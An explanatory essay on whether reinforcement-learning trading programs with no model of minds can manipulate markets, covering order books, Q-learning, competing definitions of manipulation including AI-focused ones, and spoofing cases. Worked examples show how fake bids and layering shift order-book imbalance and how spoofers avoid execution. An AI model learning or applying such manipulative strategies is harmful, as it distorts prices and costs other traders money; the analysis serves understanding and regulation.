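# Market manipulation by trading programs that have no model of human minds

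## How orders move prices, and how trading programs learn

Market manipulation means, roughly, distorting the price of an asset, or other traders' impression of its supply and demand, to profit from how they respond. Computer programs now do much of the world's trading, and some of them find their strategies by trial and error, with profit as the only measure of success. Such a program need not represent what anyone else believes or wants, whereas descriptions of manipulation usually assume a person who expects other traders to notice a large order, take it as a sign that the price will rise, and buy. In simulated markets, some of these programs have nonetheless arrived at strategies that look like manipulation. Programs that set the prices of ordinary goods have also arrived at prices that look like a cartel's.

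### The limit order book

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell an asset, ranked by price. More than half of the world's financial markets work this way, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The small order book below adapts an example from that survey, with illustrative quantities.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
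|---|---|---|
| $1.55 | | 400 |
| $1.54 | | 200 |
| $1.53 | | 300 |
| $1.50 | 200 | |
| $1.49 | 100 | |
| $1.48 | 300 | |

A bid is an offer to buy, and an ask is an offer to sell. The best bid here is $1.50 and the best ask is $1.53. The difference between them, three cents, is the spread. The mid-price is halfway between them, at $1.515, and people often use it as "the price" between trades.

Suppose a trader now submits a limit order to buy 300 shares at $1.51 or less. No seller will accept that price, so the order joins the book and waits. The best bid is now $1.51, the spread narrows to two cents, and the mid-price rises to $1.52, although nobody has bought anything. If the trader then cancels the order, the mid-price drops back to $1.515. A cancellation is not odd in itself. Gould and colleagues note that the owner of the order usually no longer wishes to trade at that price.

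A market order, by contrast, trades at once at the best prices available. In the original book, a trader who sells 400 shares immediately gets $1.50 for the first 200, $1.49 for the next 100 and $1.48 for the last 100, an average of $1.4925. The sale lowers the best bid to $1.48 and the mid-price to $1.505. With 2,000 shares on the bid at $1.50, the same order would not have moved the price. An order's effect on the price therefore depends heavily on *depth*, the volume waiting at each price. *The Price Impact of Order Book Events* (2010) cites earlier findings that low depth goes together with large price changes.

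### Why an order can move the price without trading

After this mechanical change, the price can move again as other traders adjust to what they have just seen. Market makers have the most reason to adjust. A market maker keeps orders to buy and sell in the book and tries to earn the spread between them. In the example, that means buying at $1.50 and selling at $1.53, for three cents a share. In return, the market maker lets others trade immediately and takes on the risk of being left with many shares that nobody wants.

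A market maker also risks trading with somebody who knows more. If a buyer has good reason to think the shares will be worth $1.60 tomorrow, a market maker who sells at $1.53 stands to lose seven cents on each, more than it earns from two round trips. The market maker cannot tell that buyer from one who merely has cash to invest, so a sensible precaution is to treat every purchase as weak evidence of good news and to raise both quotes a little after a run of purchases. *Price impact* is the change in price that follows a trade or order because others adjust to it.

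This reasoning applies most obviously to market orders, and for a long time researchers studied mainly those. Eisler, Bouchaud and Kockelkoren (2009), in *The price impact of order book events*, pointed out that anybody on an electronic market can place either market or limit orders, so a well-informed buyer may well post a bid and wait to save on costs. A new bid should then push the price up, and cancelling it should remove some of that pressure. They tested this on 14 NASDAQ stocks over 53 trading days in the spring of 2008 and found that limit orders had a similar impact to market orders, though a somewhat smaller one. They also split the impact of an event into an immediate jump and two slower effects, one on how often later orders and cancellations arrive and the other on how far those later events move the price.

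The slower parts are the place to look for other traders' reactions, but they don't prove that anyone reacted. Orders in the same direction tend to follow one another, and one investor splitting a large purchase into small orders would produce some of the same pattern. Eisler and colleagues deliberately left traders' motives out of their model.

The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, questioned a sample of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Its report *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes widespread use of models that predict prices mainly from the state of the order book and the activity in it, rather than from any analysis of what the asset is worth. In one of the regulator's examples, a model gives a large positive weight to the volume of buy orders, so the more shares people bid for, the higher the predicted price. Many programs trade on some such measure of order-book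 imbalance. These programs use waiting orders as data whether or not the orders ever trade.

### Who trades, and with what

Programs do most of the trading in the largest markets, though good current figures are hard to find. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* quotes estimates, attributed to 2022, that programs account for about 60 to 73 per cent of trading volume in US shares, 40 to 50 per cent in European shares and more than 70 per cent in futures. Some published figures rest on older data than they appear to. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* reports that high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, makes up 24 to 43 per cent of European share trading. The same range appears in CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note on a European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) study of trading in 100 stocks in May 2013.

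*NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) reports that orders from servers housed at India's National Stock Exchange, where fast programs run, made up a record 43.4 per cent of turnover in shares in the financial year that began in April 2026. *On the way out* (Mampatta, 2026) uses exchange data to show that the share of turnover from dealers who enter orders for clients fell from more than 60 per cent in the 2015 financial year to about 25.1 per cent in 2026. Not all of that business went to programs, since many Indians now trade from their phones. Private investors also remain active in the American market. *Market Metrics That Matter* (Cboe, 2026) reports that they accounted for 23.0 per cent of activity on one US exchange, EDGX, in July 2026. An order placed today may therefore meet one from a person, a person's own program, or a program that manages other people's savings.

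Some programs, called *execution algorithms*, carry out a decision that somebody has already made, for instance by splitting a pension fund's large purchase into small orders to avoid driving up the price. Others, called *trading algorithms*, choose what to buy and sell. Either kind can run entirely on fixed rules, such as "if the price falls two per cent below its hourly average, buy 100 shares". A person wrote each of these rules and can be asked what it was for.

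Machine learning loosens this connection by degrees. The models the AFM found in 2022 had learned from past data to predict a price, but the programs around them could take only a limited range of actions. The regulator found no reinforcement learning, in which a program learns for itself which action to take, although some firms expected to use it soon. This has probably changed since. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) cites a Nasdaq system that uses reinforcement learning and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved. A 2026 ESMA briefing refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading, and the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms among the risks it tracks. Trading agents built on language models are newer still, and *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues,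 2026) surveys them, drawing on 185 studies. No one knows how much of the market any of these learning programs make up. Itay Goldstein says in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms. Most of what is known about how learning programs trade comes from simulations.

### Learning from profit alone

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Q-learning is a common and fairly transparent version of it. The program keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each pairing of a situation (the *state*) with a possible *action*. The Q-value estimates the long-run profit from taking that action in that state.

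Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, describes a trader simple enough to set out almost in full. Its state consists of at most seven yes-or-no conditions, among them whether it holds any shares, whether it has unfilled orders in the book, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It has at most six actions:

- buy at once at the available price
- offer to buy slightly below the current price
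- sell everything it holds
- cancel its open orders
- cancel them and place a fresh offer to buy
- do nothing

The program's reward is its gain or loss in dollars when it sells, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange. Seven yes-or-no conditions define its state, and none of them concerns what another trader thinks. They make 128 possible states, so a table covering all of them would hold 768 numbers, six for each state.

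After each action the program corrects a single entry in the table. In the notation of Dou and colleagues, slightly simplified, the rule is:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action taken, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for s′, which is the estimated value of the best action from there. The discount factor ρ, a little below 1, makes later profit count slightly less than immediate profit. The learning rate α sets how much one new experience changes the old estimate.

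Suppose the program holds shares, has no open orders, and places an offer to buy more, slightly below the market. The table gives this action a value of $2.00. The exchange message costs ten cents, so r is −0.10. By the next step the price has risen, selling would now meet the profit target, and the highest entry for this new state is $5.00. With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.95, the bracket comes to −0.10 + 0.95 × 5.00 = 4.65, and the new value is 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 4.65 = 2.265. If this happened twenty times in all, the entry would climb to about $4.33.

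The offer to buy cost ten cents, but its value went up because a better state came after it. The calculation doesn't include the reason the price rose. Other traders may have taken the new bid as a sign of demand, or the rise may have been a coincidence. A coincidence won't keep recurring, so over many trials the value will fall back unless the order causes the price to rise.

For this to work, the program has to try actions other than the one it currently rates highest. Q-learning programs therefore act at random some of the time and otherwise pick the action with the highest value, and the share of random actions shrinks as training goes on. In the baseline experiments of Dou and colleagues, that share takes more than a million rounds to halve. Running that many experiments in a live market would be expensive, which is one reason to train such programs in simulated markets. The random actions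 work much like a randomised trial, because they separate what an order causes from what happens to coincide with it. They do so less clearly when several programs learn at once, because each program changes the market for the others as it learns.

A program of this kind is *model-free*, meaning that it learns which actions pay without learning to predict how its environment will change. Its table holds only values, so it cannot predict how a bid would change the price. A program that *plans* predicts how its present actions will change later situations and chooses accordingly. It might estimate that a bid of a certain size raises the price by a cent six times in ten, and then compare sequences of orders before sending any. Goldstein distinguishes "reactive" Q-learning, which only responds to past outcomes, from versions with enough added structure to anticipate events.

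A model-free learner can pick up a strategy with several steps. The discounted term in the update passes value back from a profitable sale to the state before it, and from there to the action that led to that state. With enough repetition, the table can come to favour a costly opening move whose payoff arrives much later, even though the program never looks ahead. A program that does plan ahead does not necessarily have a *model of minds*, meaning an internal representation of what others believe, want or intend. It may have only a good record of how prices respond to orders.

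What a trading program can learn depends on who else is in the market. Simulations often include zero-intelligence traders, which submit random orders within a budget or around a private valuation of the asset. Byrd put 500 of them into his simulated market. A learning program can't gain by changing how the order book looks if the other traders ignore it. Real markets contain market makers who revise their quotes, prediction models that count the bids, and people who watch the price and consider buying. All of them respond to orders, and their responses affect the program's profit. This raises the question of whether a program that sees only prices, orders and its own profit can change what people do.

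## What counts as manipulating a market

Every trade affects other traders a little, and nearly everyone who trades hopes to profit. Manipulation must therefore be narrower than moving a price for profit, but there is little agreement on how to define it. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) report in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* that after more than eighty years of federal law on the subject, American courts still disagreed about whether trading alone could ever be illegal manipulation.

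Most of the rival definitions give similar answers about people and come apart over programs. Five invented cases make the differences easier to see:

- An honest buyer, say a pension fund, purchases two million shares because it wants to hold them. The price rises from $10.00 to $10.30 while it buys.
- A market maker posts thousands of offers an hour and cancels nineteen in every twenty as prices change.
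- A poker player bluffs, betting heavily on a weak hand until the others fold.
- A human spoofer wants to sell shares, so they place large bids that they mean to cancel. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them and withdraws the fake bids.
- A learning program places the spoofer's exact orders, at the same prices and moments, because such orders earned money in training. Nobody suggested them, and the program has no model of minds.

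### Lies, sabotage and plain trading

Economists usually sort manipulation by method, following *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992). One method is to spread false information. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) describes Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by buying shares and promoting them on Yahoo message boards. Another is to change what the asset is worth. For example, a manager could borrow and sell shares in their own company, shut a factory, and buy the shares back after the price fell. The third method, trade-based manipulation, consists only of buying and selling.

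It isn't obvious that this last method can work. Suppose buying 1,000 shares pushes the price steadily from $10.00 to $10.20, and selling them pushes it steadily back down. The manipulator buys and sells at an average of $10.10 a share and loses money on fees. Aggarwal and Wu call this the unraveling problem.

Allen and Gale showed that a manipulator who knows nothing about a company can profit from trading its shares if other investors think a large buyer may know something. In their model, investors have to guess whether the buyer is informed, so they value the shares more highly after the purchase, and the manipulator can then sell to them for more than it paid.

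Aggarwal and Wu found 142 manipulation cases in US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) releases from 1990 to 2001. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, so their own selling had not wiped out the gain. These cases are limited evidence of manipulation by trading alone, because most also involved rumours or sham trades, and the sample includes only people whom the SEC pursued. Citigroup's trading on 2 August 2004 is a clearer example. In two minutes the bank placed orders to sell €11 billion of European government bonds on an electronic market whose rules required dealers to keep quoting prices. It later bought back €4 billion and made about €15 million.

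The spoofer is a trade-based manipulator if that category includes orders as well as completed trades. The program is one too, because the categories are based on method and both use the same method. But the pension fund also "just buys", so the categories don't explain what is wrong with the spoofer's orders.

### Purpose and harm

In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that nobody had a satisfactory definition of manipulation and that the law should abandon the concept. A false statement can be checked against the facts, but a large purchase looks the same whether the buyer believes in the company or only wants to push up the price. A US appeals court that cited them described the "true believer" who accumulates shares and bids high on little evidence. Only intent separates that investor from a manipulator, and intent is usually ambiguous. Fischel and Ross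 worried that punishing trades based on intent would deter honest investors whose trades improve prices. They also doubted that manipulation by trading could be profitable, for much the same reason as in the unraveling problem.

Fox and colleagues think a bad purpose can be identified by elimination. People trade because they have studied a company, because they have savings to invest or need cash, or because they earn a living by supplying liquidity. If none of these reasons explains a trade and the trader still expects a profit, the profit must come from the price movement the trade causes. Fischel and Ross recognised a similar idea but thought nobody could apply it in practice. The test does sort human cases sensibly. A pension fund wants the shares and a market maker wants the spread, while a spoofer's bids have no use except to move the price. A poker player also means to profit from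 a false impression, so intent to mislead can count as market manipulation only when there is a market to mislead.

The program has no purpose in the ordinary sense, so on this definition it does not manipulate the market. Fox and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a trader profits because her trades happened to move the price more when she entered her position than when she exited it. She did not know this was happening, and they would not call her a manipulator even if her trades matched a manipulator's exactly. The program is equally unaware, but its profit is not accidental, because it places these orders only after similar ones have made money.

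An investigator could also find the source of a program's profit by running a copy of it in a simulated market where the other traders ignore unfilled bids. Nobody can do this with a person. If the large bids stop making money, the profit came from the other traders' reactions. This would apply part of the test that Fox and colleagues propose, but it would leave out purpose, which their definition requires.

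Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, proposed to call a strategy illegal manipulation only if it makes both prices less accurate and markets less liquid. They chose these criteria because accurate prices help direct resources to good uses and liquid markets let people pass on risks cheaply.

The definition requires damage to both price accuracy and liquidity because ordinary trading often harms one and helps the other. In slides from a 2009 talk, Kyle and Viswanathan explain that informed traders make prices more accurate but markets less deep, since market makers have to protect themselves. Traders without special information may add noise to prices, but they make the market deeper. The pension fund is therefore not manipulating the market, whether or not it has special information. The slides also list as benign routine market making and a kind of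 bluffing in which a well-informed buyer makes a few sales to disguise its buying. Poker falls outside the definition because it has no market price or liquidity to damage.

Spoofing seems to fail on both counts. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) used order records that identified individual users, and treated the SEC's announcements of legal action as external events that reduced spoofing. Their results indicated that spoofing makes returns more volatile, trading more expensive and prices less efficient. The program's identical orders should do the same damage if other traders respond to them in the same way.

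Even so, the program falls outside Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, because they also require that the violator intend to pursue the harmful scheme. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes them as saying that legal and illegal schemes may look identical, "differing only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator". Their proposal keeps the part of Fischel and Ross's problem that concerns intent, though it is easy to misremember as a test of harm alone.

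Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, goes further. He concludes that reinforcement-learning traders could manipulate markets regardless of what any human intended, and proposes a "harm-centric" definition. A definition based on harm alone would cover such programs, but it might also cover a clerk who types two extra zeros into a sell order, since that can also distort the price and drive market makers away. Fox and colleagues object that Kyle and Viswanathan's test is too narrow. It would not count a strategy as manipulation if the strategy distorted prices badly but improved liquidity slightly, even though the market would be better off without it.

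### Manipulating a person

Philosophers have mostly asked what it means to manipulate a person, usually with parents, colleagues and advertisers as examples. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The pension fund may hide its purchase by splitting it into small orders, but it does so to avoid influencing anyone. The market maker isn't trying to influence anyone either. The bluffer hides something on purpose, but the other players agreed to a game that allows bluffing. The program doesn't meet the definition because it lacks intent.

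Many philosophers describe manipulation as bypassing a person's reason. Spoofing by a human does not fit this description neatly, because another trader who sees apparently heavy demand and raises a bid is reasoning quite well from a false premise. Accounts of manipulation as tricking or subverting reason fit spoofing better.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk proposes that manipulation is *careless* influence, meaning that the aim of showing the other person good reasons does not explain how the manipulator goes about influencing them. *Rethinking Manipulation* renames this indifference, because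 "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators are often scheming and clever.

This describes the spoofer well, since they choose the size of a bid for its effect on the price, regardless of whether it gives anyone a good reason to buy. It describes the program even better, because the program's table of Q-values contains nothing about good or bad reasons to buy, whereas a liar usually keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

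Indifference cannot be the whole definition, though, because the pension fund isn't trying to show anyone good reasons either. It avoids counting as a manipulator only because it isn't trying to influence anyone. Can a program try to influence anyone? *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* sets the boundary at influence that is not accidental, which seems to include a program that repeats an order because of what the order does to the price. Klenk is more hesitant in the earlier paper, allowing that software might itself be an agent of manipulation but doubting in a footnote that hidden influence with no intention behind it would qualify. The poker bluff counts as manipulation on this account, so manipulation need not be wrong.

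In their paper *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue that manipulation doesn't require intention. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* states the view more briefly and describes its main difficulty with an example. Somebody sets off a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated him. The philosophers hope to revise the view so that it covers Instagram's algorithm but excludes cases like Daniel's. One natural repair would be to count only influence that a person or system keeps exerting because it works. This would make the learning program a manipulator, but not the person who influenced Daniel.

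These accounts are also hard to apply to markets because they describe manipulation as something done to a person. A fake bid may mislead only another program, which has no faculty of reason to bypass or subvert. The program's owner loses money, but it is less clear that anyone has manipulated the owner. The economists' definitions avoid this question because they are based on prices and liquidity.

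### Four marks for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use and the problems with each, but does not settle on one definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if changing their behaviour is one way its actions can raise its reward. The program has this incentive because its bids make money only when other traders react. The pension fund does not, because the rise in price costs it money. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do or believe. Traders who see the program's bids do not know that it will cancel them. One way to judge *harm* is to ask whether a person would have been better off without the action. A buyer who paid $10.05 would have paid $10.00 without the fake bids.

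The poker bluff shows how hard covertness is to define. The bluffer has an incentive to mislead the other players and intends to do so, and the players who fold lose money. They know that people bluff, but not that this bet is a bluff. Carroll and colleagues think that influence is not manipulation if a person knows about it and genuinely accepts it, but they leave open how much the person has to know.

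*Intent* is the difficult criterion. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They cite a more exact definition by Hal Ashton, a co-author, under which a system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The program could have done nothing, it observes the higher price, and it gains from selling at that price. But it does not foresee that its action will raise the price, because it is a model-free learner.

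A program that plans would meet all four of Ashton's conditions for intent even if it didn't represent any trader's beliefs, so intent in this sense doesn't require a model of minds.

Carroll and colleagues also consider testing for intent by asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. While the program is still learning, it would, because it would stop placing bids that no longer moved the price. Once training ends and the table no longer changes, it would keep placing them. This approach makes the program's intent depend on whether somebody left the learning switched on, which seems odd.

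Leaving out intent also causes problems. The first fake bid may be a random action the program tries in training, but it could still be covert and harmful, and the program would have an incentive to place it. Carroll and colleagues find a definition that includes such accidents too lax. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, likewise use intent to separate systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do it on purpose. The trained program doesn't quite fit either description, because it has no plan but places fake bids whenever they are profitable.

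The table compares the program with the human spoofer under each definition.

| Definition | Human spoofer | Program with the same orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues: trading only to profit from one's own effect on the price | Yes | No, it has no purpose |
| Kyle and Viswanathan: an intended scheme that harms both price accuracy and liquidity | Yes | No, although the harm is the same |
| Harm without intent, the direction Azzutti favours | Yes | Yes |
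| Susser and colleagues: intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Probably | No |
| Klenk: influence indifferent to showing good reasons | Yes | Yes, if learning from profit can stand in for an aim |
| Pepp and colleagues: manipulation without intention | Yes | Probably |
| Carroll and colleagues: incentive, intent, covertness, harm | All four marks | Three marks, with intent in dispute |

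A definition could keep intent by looking for it outside the program. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking to the intentions of an AI system's designers or users, the purpose of the product, or the effects that people could have foreseen. The first two do little to distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading, because the trading program's designers and users wanted it to make money, as the pension fund's managers do, and a trading product has no other purpose. Foreseeable effects are more promising, since anyone who trains a program on profit in a market where bids move prices might expect it to discover this. But failing to prevent a foreseeable harm is closer to negligence than to intent, as the paper acknowledges.

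## Spoofing and layering: misleading others with orders that are never meant to trade

Spoofing is placing orders that one intends to cancel before they execute, so that others misread supply or demand. It works on traders who treat waiting orders as data. Many of them summarize the order book with a single number, the *order-book imbalance*, which is the volume offered to buy minus the volume offered to sell, divided by the total. It ranges from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) cites a large body of research that uses the imbalance to predict which way the price will move next.

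Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00, the best ask is $10.02, and each side of the book shows 200 shares, so the imbalance is 0. A spoofer owns 100 of the shares for sale and could sell them immediately for $10.00, but would rather get $10.02.

1. The spoofer bids for 1,800 shares at $9.99, a cent below the best bid. The book now shows 2,000 shares on the buying side and 200 on the selling side, and the imbalance jumps to 1,800/2,200 = 0.82.
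2. Programs that trade on imbalance predict a rise and buy the shares on offer at $10.02, including the spoofer's 100.
3. The spoofer cancels the bid for 1,800 shares.

The spoofer has made $2 more than it would have by selling immediately. The buyers hold shares in a market that has just lost nine-tenths of its apparent demand. The spoofer can then run the scheme in reverse, with a small genuine bid and large fake offers, to buy the shares back cheaply.

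The genuine order does not have to come first. The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets (where people trade contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now), described a trader at the Korean firm Mirae Asset Daewoo who placed the fake orders first. The trader then placed a small genuine order on the other side and cancelled the fake orders within seconds of the genuine one trading.

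### Keeping the fake order from trading

The spoofer risks someone accepting the fake bid. If a fund sells 500 shares at the market price while the bid is waiting, the buyers at $10.00 take 200 and the spoofer has to buy the other 300 at $9.99.

In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) work out when this risk is worth taking. In their simplest example, a trader wants to buy two shares, so the fake order is an offer to sell. One share is on sale at $10, one at $11 and so on, so buying two now costs $21. If the trader waits, every price goes up or down by $1, and the two shares cost $23 or $19. When a rise and a fall are equally likely, the average cost is still $21, so waiting gains nothing.

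A fake offer makes the selling side look heavier and a rise less likely. If the probability of a rise falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the average cost of waiting is 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 23 = $20.60. With probability q, however, somebody buys the fake share, and the trader has to replace it with one from further up the book, which costs $1 more than the sale brought in. This raises the average cost to $20.60 + q. If q is 0.1, spoofing saves 30 cents. If q is above 0.4, buying honestly at the start would have cost less.

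One way to keep q low is to place the fake order away from the best price. According to Fabre and Challet, spoofers hardly ever bid at the best price itself, because an execution algorithm looking for a good moment to make a large sale might take the whole order. But the order still has to be at a price that other traders watch. A program that compared only the best bid with the best ask would have calculated an imbalance of 0 throughout the example above. Tao and colleagues therefore use a measure that counts orders at several prices and gives each price its own weight. They fitted it to data from TMX, which runs the Toronto exchange. Fabre and Challet report that the weights did not simply shrink with distance, so an order some way from the best price can apparently move the market more than a closer one.

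Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive prices. In the example, the spoofer might bid for 600 shares at $9.99, 600 at $9.98 and 600 at $9.97. A program that counts all of these prices equally gets the same imbalance of 0.82. To a person, the bids could seem to come from several buyers who disagree slightly about the price, which is presumably harder to dismiss than one large bid. A large sale would also reach the $9.99 order first, so the spoofer might have time to cancel the rest.

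### How often it happens and what it earns

Public market data do not show which orders come from the same trader, so researchers need records that identify accounts to match a cancelled bid with a sale on the other side. *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) uses such records, which the Korea Exchange supplied and which cover every order and trade.

Until the end of 2001, this exchange published the volume at the five best prices and the total volume on each side of the order book. A huge bid far below the market price would almost certainly never trade, but it increased the published total. Lee and colleagues found that some investors placed such orders and earned substantial extra profits. Roughly half of the spoofing orders accompanied day trading. The spoofers favoured volatile, low-priced shares in small companies whose managers disclosed little.

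At the start of 2002 the exchange stopped publishing the totals and showed the ten best prices instead of five. Spoofing orders then became far less frequent. An honest buyer hoping for a bargain had no obvious reason to give up when the totals disappeared, so the drop is good evidence that traders placed these orders for others to see. This compares only one exchange before and after the change, and other things may have shifted at the same time, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The new rule still left room for spoofing, because a fake bid at the eighth-best price, whose details were hidden before, now appeared on everyone's screen.

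In *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) searched orders in 127 stocks traded in Canada between May 2010 and July 2011 for a pattern drawn from recent court cases. In this pattern, a trader places a genuine order, adds a larger one on the opposite side within a second, makes no trade on that opposite side in the same second, and deletes the larger order within a second of the genuine one trading or disappearing. The average stock had 128 of these larger orders a day. In about five of those cases the genuine order traded, which Brogaard and colleagues count as a success, although it might have traded anyway. The counts are heavily skewed, so a small number of stocks or days may account for much of the total.

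Brogaard and colleagues think their count of 128 is too low, because they chose strict criteria to avoid including market makers. They counted only fake bids above the best existing bid and fake offers below the best existing offer. These criteria would leave out everything the Korean spoofers did, since their bids sat far from the market, and the Mirae trader, whose fake orders came before the genuine one. But some traders who simply changed their minds quickly must also fit the pattern. The count is best read as a rough measure of how often one style of spoofing occurs.

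Fabre and Challet estimated how many orders could be profitable spoofs. They trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. From this they calculated what a spoofer could expect to gain by placing it. Over four days, 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market. These orders were not necessarily spoofs, because a genuine large bid moves the price just as a fake one does.

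Spoofing becomes less effective as the order book gets deeper. With 100,000 shares on each side instead of 200, the fake bid for 1,800 would raise the imbalance to less than 0.01, and few programs would respond. In *The Effect of Liquidity*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing in simulated markets was much less profitable, and did less harm to other traders, when liquidity was high.

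### Why traders go on reading the book

Spoofing has been a federal offence in American futures markets since 2010. Simulations by Byrd suggest that traders can protect themselves from it by ignoring orders that have not traded. Before training any learning program, he wrote a spoofer by hand and put it into a market with three kinds of trader: 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 that compared the market price with their own valuation, and ten fast programs that traded on order-book imbalance. The spoofing hurt only the imbalance traders. The others, which ignored the order book, did slightly better than before.

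Byrd's explanation for that last result is that the imbalance traders had presumably been making money at the others' expense until the spoofer stopped them. This also shows the flaw in the defence, because reading the order book paid well while the orders were genuine, and a trader who stops reading it loses that income.

Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) show in *Spoofing in Equilibrium* that spoofing can persist even when the market maker knows exactly how common it is. In their model, some traders know what an asset is worth and some don't, and any of them may cancel an order. Some cancel because their plans have changed and others because they never meant to trade, but the market maker cannot tell them apart.

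In a made-up example, a share is equally likely to be worth $9 or $11, so the market maker values it at $10. One trader in five knows the true value, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $9, a sincere trader sells with probability 0.6, because the informed fifth and half of the others sell. If it is worth $11, the probability is 0.4. A sincere sell order therefore lowers the market maker's estimate to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 11 = $9.80, even if the trader later cancels it because they no longer need the cash.

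Now suppose half of all cancelled sell orders come from spoofers who know nothing about the share. Their orders carry no information, so the best estimate after a cancelled sell order is $9.90, halfway between $9.80 and $10.00. A spoofer who wants to buy gains up to ten cents a share, even though the market maker has correctly allowed for spoofing. Ignoring cancelled orders would be worse, because the market maker would keep valuing shares at $10.00 when they are worth $9.90 on average, and informed sellers would profit from the difference.

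Spoofing becomes less profitable as more traders do it, because cancelled orders become less informative. The discount shrinks until it just covers the penalty a spoofer can expect for being caught. If nobody ever cancelled for honest reasons, the market maker could ignore cancelled orders and spoofing would no longer work. High-frequency firms that constantly cancel orders in ordinary business therefore unintentionally help keep spoofing profitable.

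Williams and Skrzypacz also predict that spoofing will be most common in markets with a moderate share of informed traders. When there are very few, orders carry little information, so prices barely respond to them. When most traders are informed, a sell order followed by a purchase looks suspicious, because someone with real information would keep trading in the same direction. The Canadian data partly fit this prediction. Brogaard and colleagues found that spoofing peaked at intermediate trading volumes, but it generally kept rising with trading costs, whereas the model predicts that it would eventually fall.

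The penalty also matters in practice. In the five days after the SEC announced legal action over manipulation, spoofing in Canadian stocks that were also listed in the United States fell by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with stocks listed only in Canada. The effect is modest, roughly as expected if spoofers weigh the risk of a fine against a profit that other traders cannot afford to take away.

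### What the spoofers and their software knew

American authorities have brought many spoofing cases. *Spoofing in US futures markets* (Verhulst and Pennings, 2025) analyses 204 from the futures markets alone. By May 2021, the CFTC and the Department of Justice had imposed more than $1.26 billion in sanctions, over 70 per cent of it from a single settlement (Vega Economics, 2021).

In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to that settlement, worth $920.2 million, over eight years of manipulation in the markets for precious metals and US Treasury debt. In 2022, an Illinois jury found Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, who had both traded precious metals for the bank, guilty of spoofing, wire fraud and attempted price manipulation. *Layered Orders* (2022), a note by the consultancy CRA, reports that prosecutors alleged the two had mainly used layering. In this case, people knew how others would react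 and taught the method to colleagues, while the software only had to send and cancel orders on request. Brogaard and colleagues cite a news report in which a former JPMorgan trader described how a mentor had taught him to place and cancel bogus orders.

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, left more of the work to a program. It layered large orders in futures on the S&P 500 share index, moved them as the market moved, and cancelled about 99 per cent of them. The program needed the current price and a rule for how far from it to keep the orders. Sarao supplied the idea that large orders would move the price. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and the authorities put his illegal gains at $12.8 million or more.

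Sarao is better known for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. His role in it is disputed. Tao and colleagues mention an accusation that he made the crash worse, while Williams and Skrzypacz write that his spoofing contributed to it. The American regulators' joint report on the crash, published that September, stressed one very large automated sale of futures by a mutual fund company. Fake sell orders would certainly have put downward pressure on prices that afternoon. But Sarao also spoofed on other days, when no crash followed, and his guilty plea establishes only that he spoofed, not how the market would have moved without his orders.

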